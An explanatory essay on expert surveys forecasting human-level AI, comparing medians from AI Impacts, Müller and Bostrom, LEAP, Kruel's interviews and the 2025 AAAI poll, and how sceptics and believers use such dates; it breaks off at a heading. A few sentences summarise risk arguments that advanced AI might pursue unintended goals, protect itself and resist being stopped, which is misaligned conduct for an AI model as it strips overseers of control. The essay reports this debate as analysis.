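# Expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive: why sceptics and believers disagree, and how to get a usable number

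## What researchers are asked about human-level AI, and what they have answered

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do about every mental task a person can. Some definitions extend this to all human work, including physical work. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a common name for much the same thing. Researchers have been estimating when it will arrive since at least 1972, and their answers range from a few years to never.

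The estimates matter because of a dispute about risk. Sceptics doubt that human-level AI is near, or that its dangers justify much effort now, and many want a plain date from people who know the technology. Believers think it may come soon enough, and be dangerous enough, to justify action now, and they reply that surveys with thousands of respondents already provide such dates. Neither side much trusts the other's sources. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for example, criticises how AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the best-known surveys, framed its questions about human extinction. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes from 2014, raises the opposite suspicion, that AI researchers remember their field's failed predictions and may lean towards late dates to stay respectable.

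Most of the answers predate the AI of late 2026. AI agents now find and exploit security flaws in real software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

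### The date and the danger

When human-level AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions. A person can expect it within ten years and think it will go well, or expect it in 2100 and dread it. Someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, should multiply the two to get a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2050. A sceptic may dispute either estimate.

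Survey designers ask when human-level AI will arrive separately from whether it will be good for humanity. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) first asked for dates. They then told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People who had attended two conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040, compared with 2050 for highly cited AI authors. On average, the conference attendees also gave higher probabilities to both the best outcome (28%, compared with 20%) and the worst (24%, compared with 8%).

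Researchers' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to lead to an extremely bad outcome don't always move together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the date by which the AI Impacts surveys gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. Over the same period, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%.

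Other polls cover only the dangers of AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threat was not their main concern. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Neither result gives a date for human-level AI, and a researcher may favour a slowdown because of harms AI already causes rather than because they expect human-level AI soon.

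### What a timeline is

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. A full timeline gives probabilities for several years. For example, an invented respondent, Ruth, might say in 2026 that there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2031, a 50% chance by 2056 and a 90% chance by 2120. Her median year is 2056, because she thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to exist by then. She therefore gives a 40% chance that it will arrive between 2031 and 2056, a 40% chance that it will arrive between 2056 and 2120, and a 10% chance that it will arrive later or never.

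If pressed for a single number, Ruth would probably say "thirty years". A listener could easily conclude that nothing will happen before then, although Ruth sees a one-in-ten chance that human-level AI will arrive within five years. A colleague who gives 10% by 2050 and 90% by 2062 could also say "thirty years", and a government deciding whether to prepare for the next five years needs to know which forecast it has been given. Some people also use such a number to mean the date by which they are nearly sure human-level AI will have arrived, which for Ruth is 94 years away.

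Mathematically, a timeline is a cumulative distribution, F(t), which gives the probability that human-level AI has arrived by year t. The curve never falls, and the median year is the t at which F(t) = 0.5. If a person thinks that human-level AI may never come, their curve levels off below 1, and if it never reaches 0.5, they have no median year.

Surveys can calculate the "median" they report in two ways. Müller and Bostrom collected each respondent's 50% year and took the middle one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail into the future) to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average curve reached 50%. Both methods give extreme dates less influence than averaging everyone's 50% years would. In Müller and Bostrom's data that average was 2081, while the median was 2040, because respondents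 could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. Both figures leave out people who ticked "never", as seven of the 170 respondents did for the 50% question and 28 did for the 90% question.

Some polls record answers too coarsely to yield a median year. At AI@50, a conference in 2006, 41% of those who answered said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never", so the median answer is just "more than 50 years". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a warning by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many respondents were probably students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about machine consciousness.

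### The main surveys

The rows marked "history" contain estimates made before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they are a poor guide to what informed people expect now.

| When | Who answered | Respondents | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (history) | British and American computer scientists; reported by Michie | 67 | Computing with intelligence at adult human level | About 2022, from grouped answers |
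| 2009 (history) | Participants in an AGI conference; Baum and colleagues | 21 | Passing the Turing test, by conversing like a human | 2040 |
| 2012–13 (history) | Four groups of experts; Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 (history) | Authors at two machine-learning conferences; AI Impacts | 352 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
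| 2022 (history) | Authors at two machine-learning conferences; AI Impacts | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues; AI Impacts | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the LEAP panel | At least 264, counting superforecasters | Outperforming strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the LEAP panel | Included above | As for LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |

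The middle answer from the 1972 survey has to be reconstructed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom reprint the figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. On that reading, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50, which makes 50 years the middle answer. This goes against the common story that early AI scientists all thought success was near. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* says these respondents do not seem especially optimistic, although they had seen far fewer years of failure than later forecasters.

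Baum's group was tiny, and its members had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. Their answers still show how much the estimated date depends on the milestone. They gave 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Alexander Kruel's interviews with individual researchers, which began in 2011, gave a 50% year of 2035.

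Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people and heard from 31% of them. The overall median was 2040, the same as the median for the AGI conference participants, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the highly cited authors. So 2050 probably represents the view of AI researchers in general at that time better than the overall median does.

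A forecast date can stay almost the same while the expected wait gets shorter. In 2016 the AI Impacts respondents placed their milestone 45 years ahead, in 2061. The first report on the next survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave 37 years, or 2059 (the later journal article has 2060). The expected wait had shortened by about eight years, but six years had passed, so the date barely moved. In a little over a year, the expected wait then fell to 24 years.

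Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both call their milestone "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, but they define it differently. Müller and Bostrom mean a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts means one that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher bar. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly applies Müller and Bostrom's definition to AI Impacts' results. From here on, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning. The estimates of 2061 and 2047 can be fairly compared because both use that definition, but the earlier estimate of 2040 can't be compared with them because it uses Müller and Bostrom's.

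### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

The largest of these surveys ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It paid participants, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, when the answers were already two years old.

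To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so the HLMI date comes from 1,714 of the 2,778 participants. They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, consider what would be feasible rather than what society would adopt, and ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Half named years for three given probabilities, and the rest named probabilities for three given years.

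Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 25% point in the early 2030s and notes that individual answers ranged from within a few years to hundreds of years ahead. The survey asked another group about the "full automation of labour" (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation, and the 50% date for that was 2116.

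The 13-year shift since 2022 is better explained by researchers changing their minds, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, than by a change in who was surveyed. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but when Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents from those two conferences, who made up 58% of the total, their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

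### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has put questions to the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in repeated waves since the summer of 2025. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments. Because many panellists answer in more than one wave, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. For instance, experts who took part in both the first and eighth waves raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, on which level 8 stands for a technology like electricity.

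In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

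Compared with the AI Impacts survey's 2047, expert estimates seem to have stayed about the same, or even moved slightly later, after two and a half years of rapid progress. The comparison is loose because LEAP includes a broader range of experts and uses a different milestone. In some ways that milestone is easier, since it leaves out physical work and allows a machine that costs more than a person, which makes the later date more surprising.

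The medians also don't show how much doubt there is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Some experts are now closer to the company heads. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Recent experience gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders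 had been only a little too optimistic.

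## Why sceptics ask for a number from researchers

Most people who doubt that human-level AI is near have never worked on AI. They hear a long argument for worrying about it: machines will match people at most mental work, then improve themselves, the improved machines will have goals that nobody intended, and people will be unable to stop them. Each step may sound plausible, and an outsider has little chance of finding a faulty one, because the fault would probably be technical.

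Small errors in judging the steps also compound. If an argument has eight steps, and each is 85% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 27% likely (0.85⁸). If each step is 95% likely, the conclusion is 66% likely. An outsider who can't tell an 85% step from a 95% step therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion. Many sceptics ask instead whether the people who build AI believe it, which an outsider can find out.

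Sceptics ask for a number because it commits the researcher to a definite claim. A researcher who says that human-level AI is "a long way off" can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. One who gives a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2030 has made a forecast that others can compare with their own and check later. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, and J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, both gave those figures to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who published them in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Wang and Hall disagreed about much else, and without the figures a reader would hardly have noticed how close their expectations were. A single date passing proves little, since both men thought human-level AI would probably not arrive by 2020. Accuracy can be judged over dozens of forecasts, because about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance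 should happen.

Sceptics also care who gives the number. Campaigners who raise money by warning about AI and company heads who raise it by promising AI both have a reason to say "soon" whether or not it is true, so an outsider learns little from hearing them say it. University researchers seem more neutral, although they have careers and reputations to protect. Some sceptics would rather ask these researchers when a machine will match an insect, but they want the answer for the same reasons.

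### Kruel's question

The best-documented attempt to act on this reasoning began in 2010, when Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, asked its readers whether he should believe the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity that worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. He gave SIAI money and wasn't hostile to it. He found its case internally consistent but couldn't tell whether it was based on evidence, and he compared it to a castle in the air. He wanted to know what data its probabilities were based on, and he complained that nobody outside SIAI had reviewed its work.

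He also asked why so few other people were alarmed. The writer Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had all thought about advanced AI, but unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, none of them seemed to treat it as an emergency. Kruel suspected that many people knew more about the subject than he did and worried less than the average LessWrong reader.

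The post drew more than 500 comments. Several commenters told Kruel to read the forum's archives. He answered that he had already tried to interest academics in them, and that the academics had skimmed them and found arguments without references. Another commenter pointed out that nobody could safely run an experiment on something that might destroy the world, so people had to judge the danger by the reasoning. That is a fair reply to a demand for experiments, but it didn't help Kruel, who had asked because he couldn't judge the reasoning.

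In a comment under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Kruel later compared his position with his view of climate change. He couldn't check the climate data either, and he didn't think one clever doubter outweighed the whole field. On AI he sided with the researchers, but he took the other side seriously enough to think its work important. A reader then pointed out that his example of a clever doubter, the physicist Freeman Dyson, accepts that people are warming the planet. Outsiders can rely on experts only if they understand what the experts think, which is a good reason to ask them directly.

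Kruel began to do so in 2011. The final version of his letter, which survives in *Interview series on risks from AI*, explained that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI. It asked:

- by what years the researcher would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do science, mathematics, engineering and programming about as well as people, or better, "perhaps unevenly", assuming favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe;
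- how much harder it would then be to build an AI substantially better than humans at those activities;
- whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research;
- how likely an AI that started at a professional human level was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years;
- how important it was to research the risks of self-modifying AI before trying to build it;
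- how likely such an AI was to cause human extinction within 100 years, if someone built it without proof that it was safe.

### What the researchers answered

*Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts) counts 37 interviewees and says the series probably ended in 2012, while *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) says it ran until 2013. The 20 people who answered the date question in full gave median years of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Of the 27 interviewees whose answers AI Impacts found detailed enough to use, 10 worked on AGI, 13 worked on other kinds of AI, one was a futurist and three were none of these.

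Most respondents to the extinction question thought extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer, of Sandia National Laboratories, put the chance below 1% even if someone built AI badly. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 0.001, and the AI researcher Pat Hayes gave zero and called the idea ludicrous. Wang thought it made little sense to speak of a probability. Michael Dyer, by contrast, considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if the machines chose to keep some of them.

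Kruel wanted to know whether researchers were worried. On the whole they were not, though their dates were much less comforting to sceptics. He also put an early version of his questions to LessWrong readers in a post called *Survey*. Most of the readers who named a 50% year chose one between 2040 and 2060, and the researchers' median was earlier than that. The readers were much more afraid of the outcome, and several gave a 30% chance or more of disaster from badly made AI. The two groups differed mainly about the danger, and a sceptic who asked only for a date would have missed this difference.

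### Problems with the letters

In his early letters, Kruel asked about "human-level" machine intelligence. Hayes refused to give a date for it because he didn't think intelligence could be measured on a single scale, like the height of the sea. Kruel then named four fields of work instead, and one reader thought the replies improved a lot. The medians AI Impacts calculated may therefore combine answers to somewhat different questions.

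The early letters also asked how much money the world needed to spend on reducing the risk, and offered the answers "less", "no more", "little more", "much more" and "vastly more". A LessWrong reader found these options loaded, since three of the five called for more money. Under *Survey*, another reader asked what "require" and "outweigh" meant, and whether Kruel wanted the overall probability of a disaster or the probability given that someone had built AI badly, which can differ enormously. In response, Kruel restated several questions as conditional probabilities, such as P(extinction | badly done AI).

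Other critics said that Kruel didn't understand SIAI's argument, and that his letters read like a crank's and could prejudice researchers against the subject. There is some evidence that the letters didn't convey the argument. William Uther, one of the interviewees, expected fewer problems like those in the *Terminator* films and more like those of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and then can't stop it. He found this less worrying because such an AI wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. Readers replied that SIAI feared exactly this kind of AI, one that pursued the wrong goal without malice.

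Kruel defended himself in *Interview series on risks from AI* by pointing out that he had twice asked the forum to improve his questions and had changed them both times. When a reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* urged him to be careful about the impression he made, he answered that SIAI knew what his letters looked like.

One critic raised a deeper objection, that researchers who had never met the best argument for danger could not usefully reject it. The critic had in mind a paper by Stephen Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI would have, such as protecting itself. Kruel had read the paper and thought it assumed what it set out to prove. Another critic wondered whether the interviewees knew the mathematical theories of ideal AI on which some of SIAI's concerns rested. Kruel put this to Hayes, one of the unworried researchers, who replied that he knew the theories and didn't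 think them directly relevant to practical AI. For the others, a reader can't tell whether "near zero" means they had weighed the argument or had never heard it.

Kruel also wrote that he wanted both to raise awareness of AI risk among academics and to estimate it. These aims interfere with each other, because a letter that persuades its readers to take a risk more seriously changes the opinion it is supposed to measure.

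Many people didn't answer. When Kruel published his first three interviews, he added anonymous replies from 11 other experts who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One couldn't take part because of the policies of the large company that had bought theirs. Another strongly supported asking experts for probabilities but didn't feel well enough informed to give any in public, though they might say more informally. Several thought that nobody could usefully estimate the date, or that any short answer would mislead. One called speculation about AI a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough. Sceptics value a number because it commits the person who gives it, which is probably one reason some researchers won't give one.

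The median of 2035 doesn't reflect these people's doubts. It also comes from only 20 answers, and individual 50% dates varied widely. Wang and Hall gave 2030, while Finin gave about 2111. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of AI researchers, a 95% confidence interval for the true median would stretch from the sixth-earliest answer to the fifteenth. They weren't, and the ten AGI researchers had chosen to work on a goal they presumably thought reachable. Müller and Bostrom describe a 2011 survey in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a machine intelligence conference almost the same question that Kruel asked in his early letters. The 35 respondents gave a median of 2050, 15 years later than the 2035 median.

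Kruel's interviews show that some established researchers in 2011 and 2012 thought human-level AI was likely within about 25 years, and that few of them feared extinction. This refutes the claims that no serious researcher expected such AI soon and that everyone who understood the subject was frightened, but it doesn't establish what the field as a whole believed. The dates are also hard to score, because Kruel set no test for whether AI had reached human level. The 10% year, 2025, has passed, but people could still argue over whether today's AI is as good as humans at science and programming, "perhaps unevenly".

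### The 2025 AAAI survey

Today's sceptics can cite a much larger group. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a study of the state of the field by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of its community. The survey was answered by 475 people, 67% of whom worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up mostly means building larger models with more data and computing power.

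In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) contrasted this result with the predictions of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The result seemed to support Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments which "have to pay off".

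This evidence appeals strongly to sceptics because the respondents know the technology, most of them don't work for a company that sells it, and they doubted the approach those companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on. Some sceptics ask why people who fear AI would trust bloggers and a minority of experts over this majority.

But respondents did not have to give a date. Someone who expected a crucial new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could answer "very unlikely", as could someone who thought AGI would never come. So the 76% is compatible with the median of 2047 that AI Impacts obtained in 2023 from a group that included authors at AAAI's own conference. Parts of the AAAI study are quite optimistic about the long run. For example, its chapter on robots and other AI with a physical body reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level performance or beyond, and suggests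 researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

The answers also depend on what counts as a current approach. In early 2025 companies were already training "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. AAAI lists research on these models among the efforts to overcome the weaknesses of large language models, so some respondents may have thought of them as a new approach and others as an extension of the current one. If reasoning models led to AGI, the first group would have been right to doubt scaling, but the second would have been wrong. The answers depend on the definition of "AGI" too, and Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that different people mean different things by it.

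Rossi herself doubted the method, because she thought neural networks needed to be combined with structured, rule-based reasoning. Of the members of AAAI's community who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought such symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning required. A sceptic can learn from this what researchers believed was missing, but not how long it would take to develop.

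It isn't clear how many people the 76% represents. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. But Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the result as 76% of all 475 respondents. If the same share chose the AGI questions as chose reasoning, about 200 people gave that answer, and they may have been the ones with the strongest views on AGI.

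Some reports changed the meaning as well. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the question as one about large language models, but AAAI asked about all current approaches. According to the headline of Ticong's *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (2025), 76% of researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". A researcher who thought that AGI was ten years away and needed one new idea would have been in the 76% but would have disagreed with that headline.

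The survey is also getting old. Henry Kautz, one of the 24 researchers behind the study, told Gizmodo that most AI researchers, like the general public, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag the technology by a year or two. If he is right, the answers reflect the AI of 2023 or 2024 and are a weak guide to what the same people would say in late 2026.

### Which number would change a sceptic's mind?

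Many sceptics who ask for a number don't say what they would do with it. Kruel didn't say in his letters what answer would persuade him that SIAI was right. People who cite the 76% rarely say what they would conclude if it fell to 40%.

LessWrong readers ran into a similar problem when they discussed Hayes's interview. One thought it good news that experts were calm. Another thought it could be bad news, because people who deny a danger do nothing to prevent it. The first replied that a person can't be alarmed both when experts are worried and when they aren't. This follows from a rule of probability. If H is the claim that AI needs urgent action, and E is a particular survey result, then

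P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The probability a person gives a claim now has to equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a sceptic, Tom, gives H a 10% chance and thinks there is a 30% chance that a good survey of university researchers would produce a median year before 2040. If that result would raise his 10% to 20%, a median of 2040 or later has to lower it to about 6%. If no median would change his probability, he has no reason to ask for one.

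A sceptic can make his request for a number much more useful by writing down, before he sees the answer, what number would change his mind. If he had decided in 2022 to take human-level AI seriously once the AI Impacts median fell below 2050, he would have had to do so after the 2023 survey, when it fell from 2060 to 2047. Without a threshold, he could have dismissed the result by criticising the sample, the wording or the respondents' motives. Those criticisms may be valid, but they would have applied equally if the median had moved to 2080.

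## Why believers think a rough number is enough

A sceptic who writes down a threshold in advance will probably set it on the median year, because surveys report that figure first. Most believers would rather he looked at the chance that human-level AI arrives early. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Similarly, if human-level AI might arrive within ten years and would be dangerous to people who had not prepared, the value of preparing now depends on the chance of it arriving that soon, which a median thirty years away doesn't show.

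### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose that in 2026 a government consults two advisers, Leila and Marcus, who both give 2056 as their median year for the arrival of human-level AI. Leila thinks several hard problems remain, and gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. Marcus thinks current methods might be nearly enough or might stall for decades, and gives it 15%. The government can start a safety programme now or wait ten years. If the programme works as soon as it starts, starting now makes a difference only if human-level AI arrives in those ten years.

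Let p be the chance of arrival by 2036, d the chance that an unprepared arrival ends in catastrophe, r the share of that danger the programme would remove, L the loss from a catastrophe, and C the extra cost of starting now. Starting now is worthwhile if

p × d × r × L > C.

If d is 10%, r is one half, and C is a five-hundredth of L, then p has to be above 4%. On Leila's forecast the government should wait, and on Marcus's it should start, although their medians are the same.

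A rough value of p is often good enough. Marcus would give the same advice if his estimate were 8% or 30% instead of 15%, and he would need more precision only if it were close to the threshold of 4%. But that threshold is based on guesses. If the programme would remove a twentieth of the danger instead of half, the threshold would rise to 40%, and the government should wait whichever adviser it believes.

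Recent expert forecasts look more like Marcus's than Leila's. The LEAP experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Together these imply a roughly 20% chance within 13 years, although the experts' median year of 2050 seems far off.

### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same survey. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was exaggerating the dangers of AI, and he blamed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At his request, AAAI surveyed 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked only when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports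 that 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the answers were entirely consistent with concern. They pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom was also worried, though he thought that the medians in expert surveys left too little room for late dates, and he had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

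They also objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger. Bostrom and Müller had asked about it in their survey, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's poll can't distinguish a fellow who gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within 25 years from one who gave it a 0.1% chance, since both would have ticked "more than 25 years". But that also means the poll is no evidence for concern. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That goes too far, because a fellow could pick the likeliest of four options without thinking it was certain. Their 15% figure also combines moderately bad outcomes with catastrophe, and the same group's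 average for catastrophe alone was 8%.

In a short published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and repeated that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data. But he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, so he and Russell may not have been far apart on the date. They disagreed about whether people should already be working on a danger that was probably decades away, and the answer depends partly on how long the work takes. If making superintelligence safe needs thirty years of research, someone who expects superintelligence in thirty-five years should want that research to start within five.

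### Will there be a warning?

Many believers doubt that researchers will be able to see human-level AI coming, which makes waiting less attractive. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that researchers could feel far from human-level AI even shortly before it arrived, so that feeling gives no warning. Dafoe and Russell make the same point with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and within a few years there were detailed designs for reactors and bombs.

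The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about his own field at a critical moment, but not how often this happens, because few people retell stories of experts who correctly said something was far off.

Etzioni later proposed warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as AI that can formulate its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full Turing test. The post adds that deploying self-driving cars and AI doctors would already require solving smaller versions of the safety problem, though those solutions might not work for AGI.

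Early warning signs of human-level AI are useful only if people can agree on when one has appeared. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but a sceptic can still say that a car confined to certain areas is not fully self-driving.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

Some believers think they hardly need surveys. They argue that nothing in principle prevents people from building AI far more capable than themselves, so somebody probably will eventually. Nobody can be sure that this is more than ten years away, so a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of happening within five. They conclude that even a 1% chance justifies urgent research and precautions, because nobody can be confident that humanity would survive such AI for long.

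Sceptics reply that anyone can claim a 1% chance of almost anything. Many religions have far more followers than the belief that AGI is near, including plenty of professors, and the stakes they describe are just as high, yet few people think everyone must give each religion a 1% chance of being true. A small probability is also very hard to refute. If someone gives superhuman AI a 1% chance of arriving in the next five years and it doesn't arrive, they can still say they were right.

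*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example that helps to show where the believers' argument is weak. A six-sided die has a star on one face and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident to be that a star will come up can reasonably say 1/6, counting only the face they know about, but might say 4/6 if asked whether a star *could* come up. "Nobody can rule out superhuman AI within five years" is a claim about what could happen, and it doesn't follow that anyone should be 1% confident that it will.

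Believers therefore need a positive reason for their 1%, and they have a few. Suppose human-level AI has only a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, far lower than most surveys suggest. Spreading this evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Dividing the next decade's share by five, in case current methods are a dead end, still leaves 0.5%. Believers would then raise the figure for two reasons that don't apply to most conceivable events: some of the world's largest companies are trying to build such AI, and their systems have improved quickly.

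Sceptics answer that quick early progress is weak evidence of how far there is to go. In her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer, Ada Lovelace warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of what it could do. The first general-purpose electronic computer appeared about a century later. But believers are claiming only a small chance of rapid progress, which would have been a sensible forecast in 1843 too.

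Disagreement among researchers is another reason to avoid extreme confidence. Slate Star Codex, a blog, noted that in one survey several experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. It advised readers to "be less certain about this kind of thing". This is good advice for a sceptic who is sure that human-level AI won't arrive before 2050, and equally for a believer who is sure that it will.

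Other sceptics accept the small chance but deny that early work would help. They argue that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work, and that a law passed now would either miss the dangerous technology or ban harmless research. They also say that companies, universities and governments already give the problem much attention, so extra money might do more good elsewhere.

In the government's inequality, this claim means that r is close to zero. If that is true, no forecast could justify starting now. Whether the claim is plausible depends on how much human-level AI will resemble today's AI, which can't be settled by a survey of dates. If human-level AI develops from current models, researchers can experiment on its predecessors, but much of their work may be wasted if it needs entirely new ideas.

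### The adversarial collaboration

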